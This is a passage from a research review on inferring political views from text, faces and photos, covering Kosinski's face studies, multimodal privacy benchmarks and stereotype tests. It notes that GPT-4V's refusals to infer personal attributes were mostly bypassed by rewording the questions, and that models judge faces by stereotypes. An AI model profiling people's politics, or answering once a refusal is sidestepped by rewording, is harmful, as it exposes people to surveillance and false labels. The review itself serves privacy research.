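In the main test, GPT-4o with the maximum-confidence method scored an F1 of 0.685 on general text from Debate.org and 0.799 on general text from Reddit, compared with 0.619 and 0.606 for single texts. On Reddit, the method used an average of 2.4 of each person's 21 general texts. This complicates the 2013 forecast that more records help with diminishing returns. More posts do help, but perhaps mainly because they raise the chance that one or two are revealing.

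### Against trained classifiers

The researchers also trained ten conventional classifiers on 80% of the data and tested both them and the language models on the remaining 20%. The table shows the macro F1 scores on general text.

| | Debate.org, single text | Debate.org, person | Reddit, single text | Reddit, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier, majority vote | 0.612 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.619 |
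| Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote | 0.595 | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o, confidence-weighted | – | 0.650 | – | 0.693 |

The 0.599 may be a copying error, because it is identical to the same classifier's score for single texts. The next best score for Debate.org users is 0.577. GPT-4o's scores for people are lower here than in the main test, probably because each test set held only some of a person's texts.

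Lee and colleagues conclude that language models significantly outperform traditional methods. GPT-4o did score higher than the best classifier, but on single general texts from Debate.org the difference was not statistically significant. On Reddit, when both used the same majority vote, GPT-4o led by about 0.02, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the best classifier. Much of GPT-4o's advantage on Reddit came from the confidence ratings. The researchers gave the classifiers no equivalent because, they said, classifiers don't produce confidence scores. But logistic regression, one of the methods they used, produces a probability for every prediction, which could have served the same purpose.

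A few people had taken part in a great many debates, and a classifier may learn to recognise those people instead of their politics. When the researchers limited everyone to ten debates, the best classifier's F1 on single general texts fell from 0.612 to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.628.

On these tests, GPT-4o was only somewhat more accurate than classifiers trained for the task. The bigger change was that it needed no labelled texts, while the classifiers had learned from thousands.

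### Which topics give people away

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the topic. On Debate.org, using the maximum-confidence method, its F1 score was 0.750 for debates about politics, 0.742 for religion, 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health. Scores were much lower for sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking was similar on Reddit, although entertainment was more revealing there. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the Reddit comments are more recent and lifestyle topics have become more political.

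Topics revealed more about users' political views if people discussed them in language close to that of politics, or if many of the same users also took part in political debates. Within a topic, GPT-4o was most confident about texts with words such as "abortion" in health, "climate" in science, "Tesla" in cars and "Taylor Swift" in music. Its confidence was low for texts with words like "foods" and "car". Democrats and Republicans used some of the high-confidence words about equally often. Both wrote about the minimum wage, for instance, so the model must have used what they said about it.

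These examples also raise doubts about whether the "general" text was non-political. A debate about abortion is political even when it is categorised as health. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into categories based on their descriptions. It put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/climateskeptics under science and r/Jordan_Peterson_Memes under humour, so comments from all three counted as general.

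In the follow-up test, the researchers tried to deal with this by training another classifier to recognise political text and removing whatever it flagged. GPT-4o's F1 for Reddit users, by the maximum-confidence method, then fell from 0.799 to 0.722. On Debate.org it fell from 0.685 to 0.670. Some political comments probably remained because the filter was imperfect, particularly on Reddit, where it had a macro F1 of only 0.673 at distinguishing political forums' text from other text.

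The 2013 study of Likes had no such test. Here the remaining text still allowed predictions clearly better than guessing, but the drop in accuracy suggests that avoiding political subjects gives some protection. People who write only about sport or fashion probably get more protection.

### The missing moderates

Everyone in the Reddit test had won approval in a partisan forum, and such people may bring their political arguments into forums about cars or cookery. The researchers found that GPT-4o's accuracy hardly varied with how well received a person's comments had been, so the exact threshold for approval made little difference. But everyone they compared had commented in those two partisan forums. The Debate.org sample was selective too, because only about 8% of the 42,906 debaters in the full dataset had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats.

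Moderates and independents are therefore largely missing, and the models could not identify them because they had to label everyone "Republican" or "Democrat". The Twitter survey suggests how much this could matter. Suppose 60% of a population resembled the Reddit sample and the other 40% leaned only slightly to one side. If a model classified 80% of the first group correctly and, like the 2017 classifier, 56% of the second, it would classify about 70% of the population correctly. A language model might do better than that classifier on moderates, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

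They also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models were trained on. The Debate.org dataset was public before GPT-4o came out, so the model's training data could include some of the debates.

### Adding a summary of earlier posts

A model can use a description of the person when it reads a new post, instead of combining separate guesses. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, using an old American political forum whose users had stated their affiliations. They dropped centrists, independents, libertarians and Greens, leaving 257 users on the left or right. A model summarised most of each user's posts, and seven models then judged 200 of the remaining posts with and without the summary.

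Accuracy ranged from 34% to 42.5% without it and from 53.5% to 74% with it. Grok-2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the best result, rising from 35.5% to 74%.

The size of that improvement is misleading. Random guesses between left and right would be correct half the time, so a lack of clues alone can't explain scores of 34% to 42.5%. The models may have given answers that were neither left nor right, for example. A better comparison is the 68.5% that two researchers reached on the same forum in 2008, using a simple classifier and records of who quoted whom. With only 200 test posts, the 74% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it may not be a real improvement on the 2008 result.

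The summaries also included the first model's judgement of whether the user was on the left or the right, which the second model could simply repeat. So the experiment is best read as another test of inferring someone's politics from many earlier posts, in a place where people had come to discuss politics. Sucu and colleagues found that summaries based on 10 to 20 posts worked nearly as well as those based on 50, and that a few posts with political content were more useful than a larger random selection. Both findings fit the Reddit result, where about two texts per person were enough for the best predictions.

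### What newer models might change

The models in these tests of political inference date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable. Larger models generally did better in earlier comparisons. In the test by Staab and colleagues, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66% for the largest and 85.5% for GPT-4. A stronger model should miss fewer subtle clues and draw on more information about which tastes have recently become political. But it cannot recover information that a person's writing does not contain, and nobody knows how close GPT-4o already was to that limit.

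Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, did test models released in 2026, though on a related problem. They gave AI assistants invented users' personal records and had them answer routine messages about hotels, flights and meals for those users. Another model then read each reply and tried to guess something sensitive about the user, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. For example, an assistant that asked a hotel for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast would give away that the user had diabetes.

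When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact. But the second model still had that fact among its top three guesses for at least one of five replies in 25.2% of cases, after subtracting the rate for users without the fact in their records. The figure was about 16% for Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. The ten sensitive facts did not include political views, but the result points to a source of clues that the earlier studies did not have to consider, since some of the messages people send now contain hints added by an assistant.

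## Faces: large photo collections and a controlled laboratory study

Many people who post nothing online still have a profile picture. Facebook and LinkedIn make these pictures public by default, and anyone with a phone can photograph a stranger's face. In 2021, Kosinski tested whether a single picture of someone's face is enough to predict their politics.

### A million profile pictures

The study used one picture from each of 1,085,795 people. A dating site supplied the pictures for 977,777 of these people, who were users in the United States, Canada and Britain. The other 108,018 people were American Facebook users who had taken an online personality questionnaire between 2007 and 2012.

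Both samples used an extreme-groups design. Kosinski left out the dating-site respondents, about half, who had not chosen a liberal or conservative label. He kept Facebook users only if their profile and their answers to two questions about voting all indicated the same political leaning.

Software cropped each picture tightly around the face, to exclude most of the background, and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. An open-source face recognition network called VGGFace2 then turned it into a list of 2,048 numbers, called a face descriptor. The network's developers had trained it on 3.3 million pictures, with no political information, to produce similar descriptors for photographs of the same person even if the light, angle or expression differed.

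Kosinski used the descriptors in a logistic regression, much as the 2013 study had used components of people's Likes. He tested it by cross-validation with thirty parts rather than the earlier study's ten. A neural network gave nearly the same accuracy, and so did simply comparing a face's average similarity to liberal faces with its average similarity to conservative ones.

| Sample | AUC, all pairs | AUC, pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity |
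|---|---|---|
| Dating site, United States | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Dating site, Canada | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Dating site, Britain | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Facebook, United States | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Kosinski cites earlier research in which people correctly picked the conservative from a pair of faces about 55% of the time. Among the Facebook users, a 100-item personality questionnaire gave an AUC of 0.66, lower than the AUC from a single photo.

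Models fitted on one sample also worked on the others. The model fitted on American dating-site users, for example, had an AUC of 0.71 on Facebook users and 0.67 on British dating-site users. Kosinski gives the average across samples as 0.68, but this seems to include the four results for models tested on the same sample they were fitted on. The other twelve results in his table average about 0.665, which is only slightly lower.

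### What the model could be using

Demographics explain part of the accuracy. On the American dating site, 72% of the liberals were women, compared with 60% of the conservatives, so a model that could only tell men from women would do better than chance. The conservatives were also older and more often white. The right-hand column of the table controls for these differences by comparing only people of the same gender and ethnicity whose ages were within a year of each other. The AUC fell by 3.5 points on average, so most of the signal remained.

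The matching was imperfect because it relied on software that estimated age and sorted everyone into four ethnic groups (white, black, East Asian and Indian), with no category for Hispanic Americans. But Kosinski got the same 0.71 for Facebook users when he used their stated age and gender and a research assistant's judgement of ethnicity, so the software's errors probably explain little of the result. He also did not match people on region, income or education, which is a larger gap because these might show in a photograph through a haircut or a suntan.

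He then measured several visible cues in the Facebook pictures and tested how well each predicted politics without the face descriptor.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Facial hair or eyewear | 0.51–0.52 |
| Facial expression | 0.57 |
| Head pose | 0.58 |
| All of these together | 0.59 |
| Face descriptor | 0.73 |

Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and to look more surprised and less disgusted. These cues predicted political orientation much less accurately than the full model did, but facial structure does not necessarily explain the difference. The analysis left out makeup, lighting and picture quality, and software measured the expressions only roughly. Kosinski accepts that better measurements of a wider range of such features could fully explain the result.

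Clothing can matter too, even in a tight crop. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) labelled about 3,300 candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections as left- or right-wing by party. They turned the photographs black and white because red and blue stand for the left and right in Danish politics. They adapted an existing image network to predict these labels, separately for men and women.

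To see what the network relied on, the researchers made heat maps of the areas that most affected its predictions. These areas were almost all on the face for women, but for men they also included shirt collars. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures again to show only the face, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, the same as for women. On a second set of pictures, of members of the Danish parliament, accuracy was 61% for women and 57% for men.

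These percentages are for individuals, not pairs, so they should be compared with the roughly 66% of individuals that an AUC of 0.72 implies. The test sets were small, with about 490 candidates in all. The four-point fall among men is fewer than twenty photographs, so part of it could be chance.

Rasmussen and colleagues also checked which facial traits were linked to the network's predictions. The network was more likely to classify smiling candidates as right-wing, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women. Its predictions had a weaker link to attractiveness, among women only, and no link to a measure of facial width often used as a sign of masculinity. Candidates choose whether to smile in campaign photographs, and those on the right may have more reason to do so, so the result may not apply to people who aren't running for office.

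### The dispute over self-presentation

The main debate about what face models detect began with research on sexual orientation. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) applied a similar method to 35,326 pictures from a dating site. Using one picture per person, their model distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.81, and lesbian from straight women with an AUC of 0.71. They argued that the model worked partly because of differences in face shape, which they linked to hormones before birth.

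Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, disagreed. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, they argued that the model was picking up how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did, and gay men and women were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them.

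They then used the answers to guess which of two women, one lesbian and one straight, was straight. Choosing the one who wore eyeshadow, and tossing a coin when both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%. That is almost as accurate as the face model, which scored 71% for women, and it makes the model's result look much less remarkable.

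Their second point was that camera angle changes the apparent shape of a face. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and one from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the phone lower than gay men do, the two groups will seem to have differently shaped faces. Face recognition networks are meant to filter out such effects but don't remove them completely. The essay cites tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, on the network that Wang and Kosinski had used. Using only the network's output, a simple classifier could tell which faces were turned to the right every time in 576 pictures, and could tell happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time.

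The survey shows that self-presentation would be enough to produce the result for women, but not that the model used it. The essay gives no matching figure for men, for whom the model was more accurate.

In *Author Note*, a long online reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang say that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. Makeup and glasses can't explain this result, but camera angle could, because it changes the outline. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the research with independent data and warned that both whole-face and shape-only models might be learning from camera angle.

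Kosinski and Wang also reply that the cause hardly matters for privacy. Even if the differences come entirely from grooming, lifestyle or fashion, they argue, people make many of these choices without thinking and would find them hard to change. Kosinski made the same argument about politics in 2021. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that there is a privacy problem, but consider it a problem of mass surveillance more than of AI.

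### Photographs taken in a laboratory

One way to test the objection is to remove people's choices about how they appear in a photo. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, photographed people at a private American university. Participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe showed no makeup. Headbands and pins held back their hair. They sat at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression, and the researchers checked that their heads weren't turned by making sure both ears looked the same size.

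The 591 people in the analysis also answered five questions about their votes and views, which gave each of them a position on a scale from conservative to liberal. The researchers first predicted this position from age, gender and ethnicity, and subtracted the prediction:

remaining score = political score − score predicted from age, gender and ethnicity

They then used face descriptors to predict what remained. Each person's prediction came from a model fitted on the other 590 people.

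The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30. Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave 0.23, nearly all of it from gender. Combining them with the face gave 0.31. Two sources of information that don't overlap would give about the same result, because their squared correlations add up: 0.22² + 0.23² ≈ 0.32².

Kosinski and colleagues compare the 0.22 to the correlation between job interviews and later job performance, which is about 0.20. Another way to read it is to divide people at the midpoint of the political scale and ask how often the model puts someone in the correct half. If both the predictions and the true scores follow bell curves, the share is

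share in the correct half = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. For 0.22, the arcsine is also about 0.22, and dividing by π gives 0.07, so the model would put about 57% of people in the correct half. For 0.31 the figure is 60%.

Even 57% overstates the result if we read it as accuracy at telling liberals from conservatives. The participants had an average age of 22 and were mostly liberal, with 341 Democrats and 49 Republicans. More than half were Democrats, so the more conservative half must have included some Democrats.

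The researchers also compared the 0.22 with a correlation of 0.38, which they derived from the AUC of 0.72 for profile pictures. The laboratory signal looks far weaker in this comparison, which is uneven because the profile-picture study had dropped people without a clear label and its 0.72 still included the effect of demographics. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.22 would give an AUC of 0.60 between the two halves of a population and 0.66 between the outermost quarters. The figure comparable to the 0.66 was 0.68, for American dating-site users with demographics held constant. The conversion is rough, and the confidence interval for the 0.66 runs from about 0.61 to 0.71. Still, the result suggests that much of the signal in profile pictures could survive without makeup, beards or a choice of pose.

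### How far the laboratory result goes

Human raters seemed to do as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but this figure should be treated with caution because it was the highest of fifteen results, each for a different number of raters. The researchers showed the pictures to online workers, each of whom rated five faces, and averaged the ratings for each face. The 0.21 came from averages of 11 ratings, on the 145 faces that had that many. With a single rater per face, the correlation was 0.02, which is no better than chance. With 13 raters, it was also 0.02, on 59 faces.

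Averaging helps because raters' separate mistakes cancel out, but at best it multiplies the correlation by the square root of the number of raters. With 11 raters, that would raise 0.02 to about 0.07, so much of the 0.21 is probably due to chance. The algorithm's result is more reliable because it covers all 591 faces.

The researchers next tested a version of the model, fitted only on white participants, on official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 overall and 0.08 in Britain. With two groups of roughly equal size, a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to classifying about 55% of politicians correctly, which is only slightly better than chance. But the model had learned only from unsmiling students, so any success with smiling politicians suggests it had found something fairly stable. Another possible explanation,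 which the researchers raise about earlier work, is that conservative and liberal voters may prefer different kinds of faces in their candidates.

It isn't clear what the stable features are. Liberals tended to have smaller lower faces, but this measure alone predicted politics with a correlation of only 0.11 and did not improve the algorithm's predictions. Skin colour, eye colour and traces of expression had no predictive value. When the researchers covered parts of the pictures in turn, the areas around the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth mattered most. Hair and background hardly mattered, so those controls had worked. However, the preparation could not undo every change people make to their faces, such as plucking their eyebrows.

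A stable facial feature also need not be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways faces and political views could become linked. People may treat someone with a strong jaw as dominant, and that person may become more dominant as a result. Genes, hormones or upbringing may affect both faces and views. Habits linked to politics, such as diet, drinking and smoking, may also gradually change a face. The study did not test which of these explanations apply.

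The experiment settles part of the dispute about self-presentation, at least for politics. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues were right that researchers cannot use profile pictures to separate the shape of a face from the way its owner presents it, and that high accuracy on such pictures is not evidence of inborn differences. But self-presentation doesn't seem to explain all of the signal, because some remained when the researchers removed most of the differences in self-presentation.

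Kosinski is right that people whose views are exposed are no better off because the clue was a haircut, but the source of the clue does affect who is at risk. If a model depends on signals that people send on purpose, it should work less well on those who are hiding their views, who have the most to lose. It should also be less accurate on passport photographs and security camera frames, where nobody chose the pose. If it depends on stable features, none of these people can do much about it. The laboratory study relies on this distinction when it concludes that people have less control over their privacy than earlier work implied. Its own result, with about 57% of people placed in the correct half, also shows how little a single controlled picture reveals about any one person. The European Union has nonetheless banned some systems that use biometric data such as faces to infer political opinions.

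### Confident judgements from general models

All the political predictions described so far came from models fitted to faces with known labels. A general model that accepts images can predict a person's political views from a face without this step, and it may do so even when the face contains no information about those views.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed GPT-4o pairs of mostly computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent or more trustworthy. Earlier researchers had adjusted these faces in steps to look more or less competent or trustworthy to human viewers. The computer-generated faces did not show real people, so there was no right answer for them. Lehr and colleagues counted how often the model picked the face that humans would pick.

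| Question | GPT-4o picked the expected face |
|---|---|
| Who is more (or less) competent? | 87.8% |
| Who is more (or less) trustworthy? | 72.7% |
| Whom should we hire, fund or trust with our pensions? | 75.2% |
| Who is more likely to be a serial killer, trafficker or fraudster? | 68.7% |

For the last question, the researchers first removed any crimes that GPT-4o refused to discuss, so the experiment does not show how often it would refuse in general.

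GPT-4o's judgments of competence followed the stereotype more closely than people's do. Lehr and colleagues estimated that humans would pick the expected face about 63% of the time in the same task. When the researchers asked for ratings on a nine-point scale, the adjustments to the faces explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and less than 4% in people's.

The newer models GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were no more cautious, picking the more competent-looking face in 89% to 96% of trials. When asked whom to hire or fund, GPT-5 chose that face 97% of the time.

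None of these questions was about politics, and the experiments measure agreement with human stereotypes, not accuracy. But people also have stereotypes about what liberals and conservatives look like, and their guesses from faces are barely better than chance. A general model that had absorbed those stereotypes could judge a stranger's politics quickly and consistently but be mostly wrong. This danger differs from the one Kosinski warned about, because a false label can harm the person in the photograph even when the face reveals nothing.

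### Kosinski's forecast

Kosinski predicted in 2021 that accuracy would rise above 0.72 with several pictures of each person, sharper pictures, networks trained specifically to predict politics, and information from outside the face, such as hairstyle, clothing, headwear and background.

The sexual-orientation study had already provided some evidence for the first of these. Using five pictures of each person instead of one raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.91 for men and from 0.71 to 0.83 for women. If the model's mistakes on each picture had been unrelated, the AUC for men would have reached about 0.98. But pictures of one person have much in common, so extra ones partly repeat the same information, as extra posts do.

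The network did better when it could see collars in the Danish photos, which suggests that clothing also carries political information. Those tightly cropped photos showed only a sliver of clothing. An ordinary photograph may also show a whole outfit, a room, a car or a street, and general models can now interpret these without a labelled set of faces.

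## Everyday photos and image posts: tests of multimodal models

The classifiers that predicted politics from faces used tightly cropped photos and were trained on people whose politics researchers already knew. A multimodal model can use the whole picture. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual design. Software cuts the picture into patches, one network turns the patches into numbers, and another converts those numbers into the form the model uses for words. The model then processes the picture and a written question together. Because it was trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, it can name objects, read signs, recognise places and describe clothes, and connect these with what it has learned from text.

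### Observation and guesswork in one photo

Suppose someone posts a photo of a dog asleep on a porch. Behind the dog are a pickup truck, muddy boots and a paper bag from a supermarket chain that operates in only one American state. A model might infer the poster's politics from this photo in four steps.

| Step | Example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The photo shows a pickup truck and a bag with this logo | The model misreads the logo |
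| Background knowledge | The chain has shops only in this state, so the photo was probably taken there | Someone brought the bag from elsewhere |
| Link to the poster | The porch and truck belong to the person who posted the photo | The poster is visiting a friend |
| Guess from group averages | Most truck owners in this state vote Republican, so this one does | The poster is one of those who don't |

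Anyone can check the first step against the picture, but the last step is a statement about other people, and only the poster's answer could confirm that it applies in this case.

Suppose 60% of the state's voters are Republicans and the rest Democrats, and pickup ownership is 1.5 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. The odds that the poster is a Republican are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A model that identified everything in the photo correctly and guessed "Republican" would still be wrong about three in ten such people. The boots may add very little because they and the truck are both signs of country life, so treating them as a separate clue would count the same evidence twice.

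Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* that privacy risk in images often comes from combinations of details that are harmless on their own. They place political beliefs on the second highest of four severity levels, alongside health. But they tested how well models rate an image's privacy risk, not how well models infer political beliefs from it.

### Rooms, streets and belongings

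In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test on photos of this kind. They collected pictures from Reddit, mostly without people in them, and labelled whatever they could reliably work out about each poster from the picture, using web searches when needed. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels across eight attributes.

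The best of the seven models they tested was GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted pictures.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Where the poster lives | 77 | 87.0% |
| Where the photo was taken | 92 | 79.3% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |
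| All | 554 | 77.6% |

Labels from pictures that showed no part of a person were still 76.4% accurate. In one example, GPT-4V recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall of a student's room and inferred that the student lived in Wisconsin.

These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not how much an average photo reveals. The same is true of the test on Reddit comments by Staab and colleagues, from the same research group. The location scores also count an answer as correct if the model named only the right country. GPT-4V correctly named the more precise location, such as the city or state, for 58% of the labels on where people live. The more precise location matters for inferring politics because knowing only that someone lives in the United States doesn't help predict which party they support.

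The test did not include political views. GPT-4V refused to answer 54.5% of the questions when the researchers asked them plainly, but almost none after they reworded them. It processed the whole dataset in five minutes for $12, while the researchers had needed about 40 hours, which they valued at $1,400.

All seven models are now old. Their ranking on this task closely matched their ranking on a general test of image understanding, so today's much stronger models would probably do better.

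### Ten photos of one person's life

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, moved from single photos to collections. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, each of whom supplied ten photos and answered questions about themselves. The resulting dataset, PAPI, covers twelve attributes:

- age, sex and region
- hygiene habits, daily routines and health
- spending power, income and occupation
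- personality type, social activity and leadership tendency

None of the twelve is political. But the volunteers provided the labels, so researchers can use PAPI to test whether a model's answers about people are correct, not just whether they match others' judgments of the same pictures.

The researchers also built HolmesEye, a system in which one model describes the photos individually and in small groups, while another combines the descriptions, requests missing details and produces an answer. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, HolmesEye scored 90.5 out of 100 on average. The same model scored 79.7 when given only the photos and a carefully written question. Liu and colleagues report this 10.8-point difference as a "10.8%" improvement.

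Fifty educated human participants did the same task as HolmesEye on a random sample of 50 people from PAPI. The participants, who could use search engines, scored 75.5 on average and took about 11.5 minutes per person, compared with about 3.5 minutes for HolmesEye. The gap in scores was largest for social attributes such as income and occupation, where HolmesEye scored 92.3 and the participants 69.3.

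The researchers marked sex as right or wrong, but for seven other attributes they gave credit for answers close to the true value. For another four, including age and occupation, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that produced the answers, judge how similar each answer was to the truth. A score of 90.5 therefore doesn't mean that 90.5% of the answers were right. The differences in scoring probably also explain why HolmesEye appears to be better at judging someone's leadership tendency (96.8) than their sex (91.4).

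The photos probably also revealed more than ten random pictures from someone's phone would, because Liu and colleagues asked the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes. Volunteers could substitute similar public images for their own.

Part of Kosinski's 2021 forecast was that several pictures would work better than one. In this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score did rise with the number of photos when the researchers questioned it directly.

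| Photos per person | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 62.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 80.1 |

The other three models in this comparison showed the same pattern, with large gains at first and almost none from the eleventh photo. The selection of photos may explain part of this. If a volunteer picked one photo to hint at their job and another to hint at their health, a model that saw only half the set would have no clue to some attributes. With a random collection, the gains might be smaller at first but continue for longer.

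In all these tests, the model received one person's photos already grouped together. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *MultiPriv* whether models could group photos themselves by linking faces, documents and other clues across pictures of 40 invented people. They report that 60% of widely used models could link and infer facts about individuals, with accuracies of up to 80%. This task is closer to re-identification than to guessing someone's beliefs, but a profiler working from scattered accounts would need to do both.

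### What pictures add to words

Many people post pictures with text, and the text alone may give a model good clues. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, measured the difference that pictures make. They used AI to invent more than 500 social media users, write their posts and generate matching images. Six models then inferred twelve traits, first from the text alone and then from the text and images. The table gives the six models' average scores, out of 100, for five of these traits.

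| Trait | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 93 |
| Age | 7 | 44 |
| Religion | 49 | 53 |
| Location | 50 | 48 |
| Hobbies | 70 | 62 |

Images helped most with guesses about visible traits. They made little difference to guesses about religion, probably the closest of the twelve traits to a political view, and made guesses about hobbies worse.

The gain for sex is exaggerated because the models must often have given no answer when they had only text. Their score of 19 is far below the 50 that random guessing would give. A bigger problem is that the users are invented. An AI model wrote each image's description from the user's profile, so the pictures contain whatever that model associates with a person of that age, job or religion. Another model may easily infer these traits because it has learned the same associations, whether or not they hold for real people.

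### The politics of a post and of its author

Political images are also hard to interpret because someone who posts a photo of a president at a lectern may be a supporter or an opponent. Qiu, Wu and colleagues found in *Late Fusion with Triplet Margin Objective for Multimodal Ideology Prediction and Analysis* that American news outlets tended to show more pictures of politicians from the other side. Right-leaning outlets, for example, used more images of Barack Obama. A model that treated a picture of Obama as a sign of support would often be wrong.

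The opposite problem occurs when a partisan posts something that anyone might agree with. In *GPT-4V(ision) as A Social Media Analysis Engine*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V 500 posts by members of the US Congress, each with an image and a caption, and asked whether the member was on the left, in the centre or on the right. It was right 60.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but if few of the members counted as centrists, always naming the larger side could have been right about half the time.

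When a post expressed humanitarian concern or supported a health measure, GPT-4V typically replied that people across the political spectrum held such views and that it could not tell the author's ideology. That is a reasonable answer about the post, but it doesn't match a label that describes the author. Lyu and colleagues suggest removing such posts from the test or giving the model several posts by the same person. They also found that GPT-4V relied mainly on text in the caption or image, so the 60.4% is weak evidence of what it could infer from the pictures alone.

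Qiu and colleagues did separate the two, using trained classifiers instead of a general model. They assembled three test sets. They labelled news articles by the outlet's ideology on a five-point scale, Reddit posts by the leaning of the partisan forum where they appeared, and politicians' tweets by the side indicated by the author's voting record. The table shows the best accuracy for each kind of input, and its last column gives the estimated accuracy of always choosing the same answer.

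| | Text only | Image only | Text and image | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (five options) | 85% | 49% | 89% | 25% |
| Reddit posts (two options) | 77% | 71% | 82% | 50% |
| Politicians' tweets (two options) | 79% | 63% | 80% | 53% |

The images carried some political information, but adding them to the text raised accuracy by only a few points. Part of that gain came from extra training on news articles and pictures. Without that training, adding images to the same text model improved accuracy by one to two and a half points on Reddit and by less than one point on Twitter.

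The Reddit images come mostly from people who are not politicians, but those people chose them for a partisan forum. The 71% measures how well a classifier can tell which side's forum a picture came from, and the same users' holiday photos could reveal far less about their politics.

On news articles, the image classifier was right 49% of the time with the whole picture but only 25% of the time when the researchers gave it just the faces, because it then put every article in the same category. This supports the idea that whole scenes contain more political information than faces do. It does not show that a person's own surroundings reveal their views, because the faces in news photos belong to the people in the story, not to the journalist or editor who chose the picture.

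### Political associations inside a model

Zhang's thesis at the University of Chicago looked for such associations inside Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Like Tam's test on tweets, it used a probe. Zhang fitted the probe to predict the voting records of members of Congress from the model's activations for their names. This gave a liberal–conservative direction, and Zhang then measured where pictures fell along it, with no further training on images.

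For 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the score had a correlation of 0.54 with the members' voting records. Zhang also tested the score on 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, including rallies, crowds, graphics and memes, and averaged the scores for each member. These averages had a correlation of 0.58 with the voting records.

These are strong correlations, but Zhang acknowledges that the model may have recognised some of the faces. It may also have seen some of the tweets, or discussion of them, during its training. Neither would help it infer a stranger's politics. The Twitter figure also depends on pictures that politicians posted as part of their work, and many of these pictures probably showed the politician or a slogan.

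Zhang then applied the measure to 25,000 general photos from Unsplash, a stock photo site. Photos of dense cities, diverse crowds, public transport, environmental protests and Pride symbols tended to score as liberal, while those of open country, cattle, cowboys and petrol stations scored as conservative. The porch with the pickup truck would presumably score as conservative too, regardless of the residents' politics.

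These photos have no political labels, so they cannot be used to check whether the associations are accurate. The associations suggest where a general model's guess about an ordinary photo might come from. As with faces, such a guess could reflect a real difference between groups or only a stereotype.

### The lack of direct tests

None of these studies measured how well a model can infer an ordinary person's politics from their everyday photos. The studies with political labels covered politicians, news outlets or people posting in partisan forums, while the studies of ordinary photos did not test for political views. Other recent work on political images also focuses on public figures. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), for instance, examines election candidates' Instagram posts and stories.

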